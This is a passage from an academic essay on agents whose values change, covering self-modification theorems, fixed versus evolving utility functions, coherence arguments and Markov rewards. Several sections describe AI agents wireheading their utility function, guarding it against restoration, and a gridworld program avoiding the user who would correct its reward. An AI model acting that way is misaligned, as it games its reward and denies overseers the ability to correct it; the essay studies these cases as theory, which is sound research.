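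A hedonistic agent uses the bug, for the reason given in Theorem 14 of the paper by Everitt and colleagues. No step can have a utility above 1, so the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent reaches this maximum by choosing the constant function at every step, whatever it does in the world. It can then play terrible chess, and may care only about preventing anyone from restoring the old function.

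An ignorant agent has no reason to use or avoid the bug. Theorem 15 compares two policies that take the same action in the world at one step and differ only in how they modify the agent at that step. The agent judges both by its current utility function and expects its current policy to choose its later actions in either case. It therefore assigns both policies the same value, and might damage its own program without seeing anything wrong with doing so.

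A realistic agent refuses to use the bug. It predicts that a future self with the constant function would have no interest in winning, and it judges that future by its current function, which rewards winning. The theorem does not cover other kinds of cheating, as Everitt and colleagues note. The agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning.

Theorem 16 generalizes the argument. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its initial function $u_1$, then every policy it later gives itself will also choose actions that are optimal by $u_1$. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than one that always acts well. An optimal agent therefore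 won't choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches. The agent might adopt a successor that would play badly after an opening it never uses, or a new utility function that leads to the same moves with less computation. A realistic agent keeps its values only in the sense that it won't swap them for ones that would make it act worse by its present standards.

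This theorem improves on Hibbard's 2012 proof (repeated as Proposition 8.1 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*) that an agent will keep its current policy. Besides unlimited computing power, Hibbard assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through the agent's observations, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that an agent changes itself only when it sees a strict improvement. An ignorant agent never sees any advantage in changing itself, so if it followed the same rule, it would never change either. Everitt and colleagues drop the rule and show that realistic agents are safe however they break ties.

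Hibbard argues that his result still allows the agent to improve its model of the world. An agent can't assess a better model by using its old one to predict the future. It has to learn the model from its past observations, and he treats this learning as part of the agent's definition rather than an action it chooses.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that only the realistic agent performs well when it can modify itself. They measure performance by expected utility under $u_1$, which the realistic agent also maximises at the start, and they admit that its success is "nearly tautological". The measure makes sense for designers who chose $u_1$ and want the agent to stick to it. It is less convincing for people, because their earliest values are not obviously the right ones.

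Heinisch instead favoured Agent 2, the hedonistic agent, but she was comparing it with Agent 1, a naive present valuer. Her complaint that Agent 1 prepares for opportunities it won't take doesn't apply to the realistic agent, which predicts its later choices correctly.

A realistic agent would also sometimes choose to change its values. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* lists the assumptions under which such an agent's only reason to influence its utility function is to preserve it. The function must not directly affect the outside world, carry information about what will happen there, or reward the agent for having particular values. If others can see the function, an agent may want to adopt a more cooperative one so that they will trust it. If a user's reaction to a change would be informative, the agent may make the change just to see the reaction.

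Agents that optimise imperfectly are a further exception. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount $\epsilon$. Discounting makes distant losses look small, so a self-modification that will be very costly later may seem almost free now. After $t$ steps in which the agent could have modified itself, the loss can be as high as

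$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 by the fiftieth and 10, the most there is to lose, by the sixty-seventh. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or utilities can lose no more than it could if it were unable to modify itself.

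### Changes from outside

If a realistic agent has full control over its values and none of these exceptions applies, the dispute matters little in practice. The agent could in principle adopt many different utility functions, but on the path it actually takes, it keeps acting as its first function requires, so we can describe it with that function without losing anything. Present valuation is harder to replace when the agent's values change regardless of what it wants, as Fernando's do when he retires.

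Everitt and colleagues leave such cases out, since in their model only the agent can change its utility function. Heinisch has a wider range of causes in mind, including accidents and programmers who correct a mistake. Some of Hibbard's designs redefine the agent's utility function at regular intervals, whether or not the change would score well under its current function. Hibbard points out that Proposition 8.1 does not apply to these designs, because the redefinition is not an action the agent chooses. For planning purposes, such an update is an outside event, like growing old, even though it is written into the agent's own program.

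Heinisch describes a version of the Simpleton case in which the agent knows that it will become a Simpleton at the next step whatever it does now. Agent 1 carries on as before. Agent 2 cares only about its utility at the present step, because every later step will get maximum utility anyway. Agent 3 has no basis for choosing, since all futures are equally good by its final utility function, so it falls back on its tie-breaking method. Agent 4, which Heinisch did not discuss for this case, would use its last free action to leave things in the best state it could, given that a Simpleton will be in charge from then on. Only Agent 4 both cares about the future by its present values and prepares for the change.

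*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more concrete example, in which a program moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the program passes the user, the user corrects the function. The program can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles.

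A program that uses running valuation sets the rewards so that both rocks and diamonds count, and then collects both. An ignorant program neither seeks out the tiles nor avoids the user. It may push rocks into the goal area and then, after the correction, remove them to make room for diamonds. A realistic program avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks, which is a problem for designers who want to correct it. If it could not avoid the user, its best plan would be to put the rocks where its later self could not move them.

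So the same initial reward function, with the same possible changes to it, produces three different patterns of behaviour, and designers may not realise that they are choosing between them. The paper cites analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally take account of their own future changes, while Q-learning ignores them. SARSA learns from the action it takes next, whereas Q-learning updates as if its next action will be the best one by its current estimates.

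## The objection that a fixed function can fit any behaviour

The program that pushes rocks and diamonds behaves in three different ways, depending on how it looks ahead, but we can fit a fixed utility function to each. A defender of fixed functions might count these fits as three successes. A sceptic would reply that they show very little, because the same method fits any behaviour.

### Building a utility function from a policy

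Everitt and colleagues describe the method in passing. Take any policy $\pi$ and give a step full marks if the agent's latest action is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and nothing otherwise:

$$u^\pi(h_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = \pi(h_{k-1}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the rationalising function for $\pi$. An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 at every step and so gets the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the environment does or the agent believes about it. An agent that has some chance of departing from $\pi$ gets less on average. If it departs, its best plan is to return to $\pi$, since each later step is scored only on the action taken at that step. So $\pi$ is optimal after every history.

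Everitt and colleagues use the construction only to show that an agent that can choose its next utility function has as much control over its later behaviour as one that can choose its next policy. They also limit the claim to the standard case, in which the agent can't modify itself.

The construction has to change if some actions end the interaction early. Suppose a program's policy is to switch itself off at the first step, but to patrol a building at every later step if it is somehow still on. Switching off yields a total utility of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on and patrolling yields 0 at the first step and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 afterwards, so the program should stay on. We can fix this by assigning 0 to every step from the first departure from the policy onwards, so that staying on yields 0 in total. But the function then assigns the same utility to all actions after a departure,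 so we can no longer infer from it that the program would patrol.

### What happens when the payoffs change

The sophisticated agent from the example with two letters foresees that its values will change and sends B twice. A function that gives 1 to BB and 0 to the other three sequences reproduces this choice.

Now suppose the agent's initial utility for AB is 5 instead of −1, with everything else unchanged. The agent still expects to send B after an A, but it now prefers AB to BB, which is worth 1, so it sends A and ends with AB. The model with two utility functions predicts that the agent switches from BB to AB once the initial utility of AB rises above 1. The fitted function still ranks BB highest. We can replace it with one that gives 1 to AB, but only after we have found out in some other way what the agent will do.

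The two-function model also covers the choice of whether to prevent the change of values, which the fitted function doesn't cover. Without the change, the agent would get AA, which is worth 10 to it at the start. So in the original case it should be willing to sacrifice up to 9 units of its initial utility to prevent the change, and in the new case up to 5.

A defender of fixed functions can object that this test is unfair because raising a payoff gives us a different agent, which may need a different function. But we can run the same test without altering the agent. Suppose someone offers the agent a prize for sending AB, and the agent values the prize at 6 before the change and at nothing afterwards. AB with the prize is worth 5 at the start, so the agent sends A and then B.

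The fixed function has to give this new history a score, which we can't work out from the old scores. We could have scored BB as 1 or as 100, with every other history at 0, and adding 6 to AB's score would put it above BB in the first case but below it in the second. The two-function model also needs a new number, the value of the prize, but we could learn it from choices unrelated to sending letters.

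### Shah's argument about coherence

The best-known use of this construction is in a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Coherent preferences satisfy conditions such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and agents that violate these conditions can end up worse off by their own standards. Someone who prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley might pay $50 for each leg of the trip and end up where they began, $150 poorer. Yudkowsky claimed that strong optimisation would remove any such failure that people could predict.

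Some readers concluded that a very capable AI must be an expected utility maximiser and must therefore pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to each twitch, and nobody can exploit it. But it isn't goal-directed in the ordinary sense, which *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

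Shah thought people would probably build AI systems that have goals. He argued that this is a prediction about what people will build, and that a theorem about utility functions can't establish it.

The same reasoning limits what a defender of fixed functions can claim. If "this agent has one fixed utility function" means only that some function on histories fits its actions, then the claim is true of every agent, including the twitching robot, the drone and Fernando, so it can't be evidence that their values don't change.

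But the objection doesn't undermine Hibbard's $u'$, the single function that replaces a pool of possible ones. He builds $u'$ from the agent's values rather than its policy, and it gives the same preferences among gambles as the pool does. By contrast, the function that rationalises the mug-making machine's behaviour assigns 1 to making a red mug after "red" and 0 to making a blue one, so it doesn't record that the machine is only 90% sure what its owner wants.

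An existence claim can still be useful for defining something. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah considers the objection that people have no true utility function because their choices contradict one another. He answers that we could in principle rank every sequence of actions a person might take, pick the best and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. A reader points out that the ranking would involve many difficult judgments, and the existence of the function does not settle them.

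### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, mostly agrees with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He observes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, including preferences about choices it never faces. Yudkowsky's claim is about behaviour observed over time. To apply the conditions to that behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

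If an outcome is an entire course of events, no observed behaviour is incoherent. The traveller who pays $150 to go in a circle and end up back in San Francisco may like histories that contain circular trips. The same traveller looks incoherent if an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, because staying in San Francisco would have led to the same state for free.

Ngo raises several problems for the version with momentary states. One is that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People sometimes choose to change their values, and blackmail or brain damage can change them too. Ngo doesn't put much weight on this, because he expects a very capable AI to protect its utility function.

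A more serious problem for him is that many people have goals that can't be defined over momentary states. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. In the final year, there may be no reliable record of who read it earlier, so no single state determines whether she succeeded. Shah suggested to him the similar case of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

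No one returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with new memories. If we count these differences, even the circular trip leads somewhere new, and no series of choices can show that the traveller is incoherent. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind, although they now remember refusing the first offer. But we are using our own judgment about which differences matter, which the theorems don't supply.

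Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, an openly subjective concept. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he still stood by the essay's overall argument.

One response to Ngo was that an agent that foresees a change in its values could make a deal with its later self to merge their utility functions. In the example of the agent that sends two letters, with the original payoffs, both selves prefer a coin toss between AA and AB to BB, so both gain from agreeing to send A and then toss a coin to choose the second letter. But once the first A is sent, the later self can get 10 by sending B, so it has no reason to go through with the toss. The merger therefore works only if the agent can bind itself to the deal, and doing so gives it a single fixed utility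 function that it didn't have before.

### Restricting the class of functions

If any function on histories is allowed, there is always one that fits the behaviour. The obvious remedy is to allow fewer functions, such as only those defined on Ngo's momentary states. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that a single fixed function over states predicts the behaviour of humans and other animals badly, and that values which depend on context do better. The essay, which describes itself as low-confidence speculation, suggests that restricting utility to momentary states is too severe. Its claim doesn't count against fixed functions on histories, because a history can include the context.

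A more flexible proposal is to group courses of events together when no optimiser, such as a person, market or training process, would select for one over another. Two random patterns of twitching by a robot then count as the same outcome, so any utility function on these groups must assign them equal utility. This rules out the function that rationalises the robot's exact movements.

If we group histories into outcomes, the claim that a fixed function exists might be false. Suppose we treat two histories as the same outcome whenever they contain the same letters, whether or not the agent was bound. The sophisticated agent chooses AA over BB when it can bind itself. When it can't, it chooses BB, even though sending A twice is still physically possible. A fixed function on letters could fit both choices only if it scored AA and BB equally. But the agent would pay to bind itself, so it isn't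 indifferent, and no such function fits its behaviour.

However, the conclusion depends on the grouping. We ignored the binding because we already knew that the agent cared only about the letters. An agent that enjoyed being bound could act the same way, and a fixed function that includes binding would describe it correctly. To justify a grouping, we need some independent idea of what the agent cares about.

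Other defenders of the coherence argument appeal to how an agent is trained. Training that grades a system on its results will penalise one that uses up resources going round in circles, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a system that values doing so. Grace likewise argues against Shah that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Appealing to training is a reasonable way to rule out bizarre utility functions, but it relies on facts about the training, as Shah said it would have to. It also doesn't favour fixed values in general. If the trainer grades the two-letter agent by its initial utilities, the change of values lowers its score by 9, and training will tend to remove the change. If the trainer wants the second set of values to take over halfway through, training will tend to preserve it.

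### Preferring simple functions

Another reply is that a fitting function always exists, but a simple one may not. When people face an unusual situation and have time to think, we may predict their behaviour better by assuming they have simple goals and beliefs than by assuming they follow simple habits. In other cases the habit is the better guide. "It twitches" completely describes the robot's behaviour, and someone who never lies is easier to describe by that rule than by the outcomes they want.

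This standard must also apply to evolving value schemes. They include fixed functions as a special case, so they can fit any behaviour too. Saying that the agent's values have just changed every time it makes a surprising choice does not explain those choices.

What makes a function simple? One common measure is the length $\ell$ of the shortest computer program that computes it. The choice of programming language affects this length, but only by an amount that doesn't depend on the function. A program for the rationalising function can run $\pi$ and check whether the latest action matches, so for some constant $c$,

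$$\ell(u^\pi) \le \ell(\pi) + c$$

If the agent really does plan with a utility function $u$ and beliefs $\rho$, then a program for $\pi$ can consist of $u$, $\rho$ and a standard planning procedure. Its length is at most $\ell(u) + \ell(\rho)$ plus another constant. Combining the two gives

$$\ell(u^\pi) \le \ell(u) + \ell(\rho) + c'$$

So the rationalising function is never much longer than a full account of the agent's goals and beliefs. Program length may rule out a huge table of arbitrary scores, but not this function.

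The difference appears when we combine the same utility function with different beliefs. Erik takes an umbrella because he thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. A friend has the same tastes but thinks the chance is 10%. We can keep Erik's utility function and put in the friend's beliefs. Going without an umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for taking one, so the friend leaves it at home. The rationalising function for Erik mixes his beliefs with his tastes, so we would need to build a new one for the friend.

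In the original example with two letters, the fixed function is shorter, since it needs four numbers and the two-function model needs eight. The extra numbers are worth having only if they help with other cases, such as the prize or the offer to prevent the change.

Fernando cares about charity until he retires and about his children afterwards. He foresees this change but always acts on his present values. If he will face ten yes-or-no decisions about money, there are 1,024 possible complete histories, and a fixed function written as a table needs a score for each, whereas his changing values can be described in one sentence.

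A defender can avoid the table by writing a program that takes this sentence, computes what Fernando would do and scores the histories accordingly. The resulting function is fixed, and the program is short. But the program contains his change of values, so it can't show that we could have left that change out.

The comparison can also favour fixed values. Consider a woman who carries an umbrella on wet days and a sun hat on hot ones. The explanation that she always wants to be comfortable is simpler than the explanation that her liking for umbrellas changes with the weather, and it also predicts that she would accept a raincoat.

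### The structure of human values

Work on how machines could learn people's values faces the same problem of unfamiliar cases. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had a chance to show it. People's behaviour reveals only a small part of what they care about, so a machine that learns from behaviour has to predict the rest. He calls this the value generalization problem.

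People solve this problem all the time by inferring some of a person's values from others. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values things like his health. Similarly, someone might value being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. A utility function that only assigns numbers to "vaccinated" and "no flu" doesn't record that she values the first because of the second.

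De Font-Reaulx proposes to calculate the value of an outcome $o$ from its intrinsic value $r(o)$ and the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on $x_i$ is the expected value associated with $x_i$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam scores having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine reduces her chance of catching it from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, so its value is −1 − (−3) = 2. If she learns she is immune, its value falls to 0.

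Someone who saw only the two numbers for "vaccinated" might think that Miriam's values had changed. The structure shows that only her beliefs did, because the flu is as bad for her as before. If she had stopped minding the flu, we would expect her to care less about washing her hands and avoiding sick friends as well. So instrumental structure helps us tell a change of values from a change of belief, and a single change in a basic value can account for many changes in behaviour.

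De Font-Reaulx uses everyday examples and studies in cognitive neuroscience to support the claim that people's values have this structure, but he doesn't test a machine that uses it. His criticism is also more damaging to some utility functions than to others. A function on complete histories can score only whether Miriam catches the flu. Combined with her beliefs, it still gives vaccination the right value, because the value of an action is an average over what may follow. The criticism applies fully to functions that score vaccination itself. The rationalising function is the extreme case, because it gives Miriam the maximum score for getting the vaccine whether or not she catches the flu.

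### Hibbard's proviso again

Hibbard remarks that we may as well use $u'$ unless the probabilities $P(u \mid h)$ express some "specific mechanism". Such a mechanism can help us cover unfamiliar cases. Suppose the mug-making machine's owner says "crimson". If $P$ is a list with entries only for "red" and "blue", neither it nor the table for $u'$ covers this word. But if the machine works out what its owner means from how people use colour words, it will probably make a red mug. We can then calculate new entries for $u'$, but we need the mechanism to do so.

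Hibbard was writing about how to design agents, and a designer doesn't have to explain the machine's behaviour, because the designer chose $P$. It therefore goes a little beyond his purpose to read the proviso as a claim about explanation, in which the pool of functions is worth keeping when it helps us predict new cases. Still, someone explaining an existing agent needs a rule for unlisted histories as much as a designer does, but can't just choose one and has to infer it from evidence that may fit several.

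## What the history must record

The construction $U(h) = u(h;h)$ works only if the history determines the agent's values. But many things can change an agent's values without leaving a trace in its actions and observations.

### Two machines with the same history

Suppose two copies of the mug-making machine hear "red" at one step and make a mug at the next. Between the two steps, a stray particle hits one copy's memory and swaps the weights on $u_R$ and $u_B$. The undamaged copy scores a red mug at 0.9 and a blue mug at 0.1, and the damaged copy does the reverse. Both copies have the same history when they choose, so no single function of actions and observations can match both sets of scores. No single policy describes both copies either, because they make different mugs after the same history.

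The same problem arises if the machine uses an unrecorded random number to decide how to interpret the word. A defender of fixed functions could average over these hidden causes. If the particle hits one machine in ten, a red mug after "red" scores an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a blue mug scores 0.18. These averages are useful for planning before anyone knows which machines the particle will hit. But they imply that the damaged copy, which makes a blue mug, will make a red one.

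A better repair is to enlarge the history. We add an entry $d_t$ at each step, which is 1 if the particle has hit the machine and 0 otherwise:

$$h'_t = a_1 o_1 d_1 \dots a_t o_t d_t$$

The two copies now have different histories, so each history can have a single score again.

One drawback of the enlarged history is that the agent can't observe $d_t$, so planning requires beliefs about its own hardware as well as the outside world.

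The repair is also suspiciously easy, because we can always add the agent's current utility function to the history at every step. The history then determines the agent's values by definition, but we have learned nothing about why they change. If a machine prefers blue because a particle hit its memory, we could learn from a record of the hit that a shield would help, but not from a record of the preference alone.

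### When the environment can rewrite memory

If something alters an agent's memory, we also have to decide whether "history" means what happened or what the agent remembers. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study environments that output the agent's entire memory at each step and may change it. They call a sequence of memories true if each memory has one entry for every step so far and extends the one before it, and counterfeit otherwise.

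An agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false by finding an action in it that its policy would not have taken. But an environment can avoid detection by letting the agent act for ten steps, deleting the last five entries, changing the latest remaining observation and then repeating the process. The remaining actions all fit the agent's policy, so the agent keeps losing half its experience without noticing. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Even then, Orseau and Ring argue, some environments could give a reinforcement learner false memories forever, because its behaviour eventually becomes predictable. They think an agent that seeks knowledge could be fooled only finitely many times, though they admit a gap in the argument.

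False memories undermine the proof that running valuation amounts to one fixed function, because the proof relies on a complete history containing all the shorter histories that led up to it. Suppose the mug-making machine receives the word "red" on Monday and makes a red mug, which it scores at 0.9. On Tuesday, the environment changes the word in its memory to "blue". We would score the red mug at 0.2 if we used only Tuesday's memory. To recover Monday's score, the enlarged history has to include every memory the machine has ever had, even those it has lost.

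A good reason to make utility a function of what really happened is that an agent could erase its own memory. In the discussion under *Utility versus Reward function*, a reader imagines an agent that could reach a better world by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. If its utility depended only on its present memory and the resulting world, it could do this and then erase its memory of the killing. The reply was that utility can depend on the full history of the world instead.

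An agent that knows its memory may be false has to estimate its own past. It may not know how many steps it has taken. Orseau and Ring suggest considering every environment and time step that could have produced its current memory, with more weight on earlier steps, but they suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

Such an agent may also need to act at random. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment keeps giving the agent the same memory and no reward until the agent takes a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it never gets a reward, whereas an agent that tosses a coin gets one about half the time.

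### Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, extend the history to include the agent's entire internal state. They first let the agent propose its next program, but the environment may alter that proposal before the program runs. They then drop the assumption that the agent has a separate computer, so the environment performs all the agent's computations.

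Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's whole state at step $t$, including its program and memory. The history is now the sequence of these states, and its value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$, $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence through step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of that step. Hibbard's equations included a maximum over the agent's actions, but this equation doesn't, because the environment determines what the agent does. The only choice left is the initial program, which the programmers select from all programs up to a certain length.

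Damage, noise and false memories change $\pi_t$, so this history records them. But the agent need not hold $u$ as its own utility function. Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The utility is 1 while a particular pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. The best initial program protects the heart, but no part of it has to represent $u$.

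The enlarged history therefore gives us a fixed utility function, but that function expresses the values of whoever judges the program. If the agent came to care about something other than its heart, the judge would still use $u$ to evaluate the results. We would need a separate description of the agent's own changing values.

It may also become unclear which part of the environment is the agent, for example if the heart drifts away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring note that $\pi_t$ may then be only a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function scores.

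### Why Everitt and colleagues leave out self-modifications

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the history records the agent's self-modifications, but utilities may not depend on them.

Everitt and colleagues argue that the utility function doesn't need to penalise self-modification, because a realistic agent already avoids harmful changes to itself. A penalty could also do harm by discouraging useful changes. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own program only after proving that the change is beneficial, might find a faster way to compute the same actions. It would be hard to write a utility function that permits only useful changes.

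Their rule also excludes the fixed function that reproduces the hedonistic agent, which scores each step by the utility function the agent has just chosen. Suppose the chess program loses a game in the same way in two histories. In one, it keeps its original function and gets 0. In the other, it installs the function that always returns 1 and gets 1. A fixed function can give both scores only if it takes the self-modification into account. So the hedonistic agent has a fixed utility function on full histories, but not on histories that record only what happens in the world.

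A history can't record just any self-modification, either. A policy is a function on histories, and there are always more such functions than possible entries in a history, so some policies can't be entries. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the agent choose only policies that have names, such as those a computer program can express. The same counting argument applies to utility functions that score full histories.

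### Histories that never end

If a history is infinite, hindsight valuation has no final values to use, but we can try a limit instead:

$$U(h_\infty) = \lim_{t \to \infty} U(h_t; h_\infty)$$

This works if the agent's values settle down. If the mug-making machine's probability for $u_R$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on, we can judge its whole history by $u_R$. But if the machine switches between $u_R$ and $u_B$ forever, the limit may not exist, and we need some other rule, such as an average. Hindsight valuation doesn't specify which rule to choose.

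Infinite histories also make it harder to translate utilities into rewards, as *Utility versus Reward function* explains. If the number of steps is finite, we can pay the agent the change in utility at each step, instead of putting the whole score on the last one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write this as

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by a new experience $t$. If only complete histories have utilities, we can choose a reference policy and let $u(h)$ be the expected utility of following it after $h$.

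This method can fail if the number of steps is infinite. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it never presses a button and 0 if it ever does. If the reference policy always presses the button, its expected utility is 0 after every history, so all the rewards are 0 and the agent has no reason to leave the button alone.

A reference policy that never presses the button works better, because it leads to a penalty for the first press. But the penalty must grow over time to cancel the discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a first press at step 50 must be about 175. The earlier result that no discounted sum can reward an eventual visit to Rome assumed that step utilities stay between 0 and 1.

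Some utility functions can't be turned into step rewards, even with no limit on the size of the rewards. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent visits Rome infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If the agent stops visiting, its running total of discounted rewards must approach 0, so it eventually falls below 0.25. If the agent then visits Rome every year, the total must eventually rise above 0.75. The agent can stop again until the total falls below 0.25, and repeat this cycle forever. It then visits Rome infinitely often, so its utility is 1, but its total never settles at 1.

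Utilities on infinite histories usually also need to be bounded, as de Blanc showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009). He considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment. If a program can find histories whose utilities exceed any given limit, some environments offer utilities that grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. The agent's utilities depend only on what it perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves.

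### Histories that may end early

An agent may also be unsure whether its history will continue. When one of AIXI's hypotheses stops early, its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter discuss what to do with the missing probability.

In one example, an agent chooses action 1 or 2 at each step and gets a reward equal to the number it chose. Each time it chooses 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 has a $2^{-t}$ chance of receiving the reward at step $t$, so this policy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

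This calculation treats the missing probability as a chance of death, after which the agent gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating it as ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. They then use a Choquet integral to value a policy by the worst way of filling in the missing predictions.

The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. The lowest reward in the example is 1, so in the worst case the agent gets 1 at every step after the predictions stop. If it always chooses 2, it gets at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. It also gets an extra 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, which is worth another 1/3. The policy is now worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer it to always choosing 1.

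If the lowest possible reward is 0, the interpretations agree, because a future of zeros is worth as much as no future. If all rewards are negative, dying early is better than living on. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in such agents. They don't know of strong arguments that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death.

How we interpret missing probability is especially important for hindsight valuation, because it affects which values we use to evaluate the agent's life. If missing probability means death, we use the agent's last values before death. If it means ignorance, we must also consider the values the agent might acquire later.

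### What the current state leaves out

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that Markov rewards can't express some tasks.

Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, each with a door. Its state records only which room it is in, and its policy determines whether it locks the door there. The owner is equally happy with any policy that locks at least one door. If locking both doors and locking only the kitchen door are both optimal, locking the hall door must be no better than leaving it unlocked. The same reasoning applies to the kitchen door, so leaving both unlocked is also optimal, which the owner doesn't want.

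The owner could penalise each unlocked door if she were willing to rank locking both above locking one. Otherwise, the robot's state has to record whether it locked the last door. By contrast, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that if a single policy depends only on the current state, the function that rationalises it is already a Markov reward.

Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that makes Markov rewards possible. The utility function must have nearly the same form as in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, but with a multiplier between 0 and 1:

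$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the experience $t$ followed by the history $h$. Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. It can therefore weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it.

The mug-making machine violates this condition when it hears the word at one step and makes the mug at the next. After "red" it prefers a red mug by 0.8, and after "blue" it prefers a blue mug by 0.6. But if the current state includes the word, a Markov reward is enough.

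Any history-dependent reward becomes Markov if the state includes the entire history. But there are so many long histories that Abel and colleagues doubt an agent could reasonably learn rewards that depend on all of them. Designers therefore need to find a small part of the history that is enough for the task.

### Combining work and play

Tasks with several objectives often need some record of the past. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which Markov rewards can express such tasks. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, by Silviu Pitis, shows that this need can arise even if each objective has its own Markov reward.

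In his example, an agent chooses between work and play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up its discounted rewards from both:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

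The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of Markov weights can avoid this problem in general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and dynamic consistency, and to rank two options equally whenever every objective does. He also requires the method to work for any set of objectives, and each objective to make some difference.

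By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, apart from a constant, with the same weights $w_i$ in every state. Dynamic consistency requires the combined value to have its own discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. Comparing these two descriptions for objectives 1 and 2 gives

$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_\Sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

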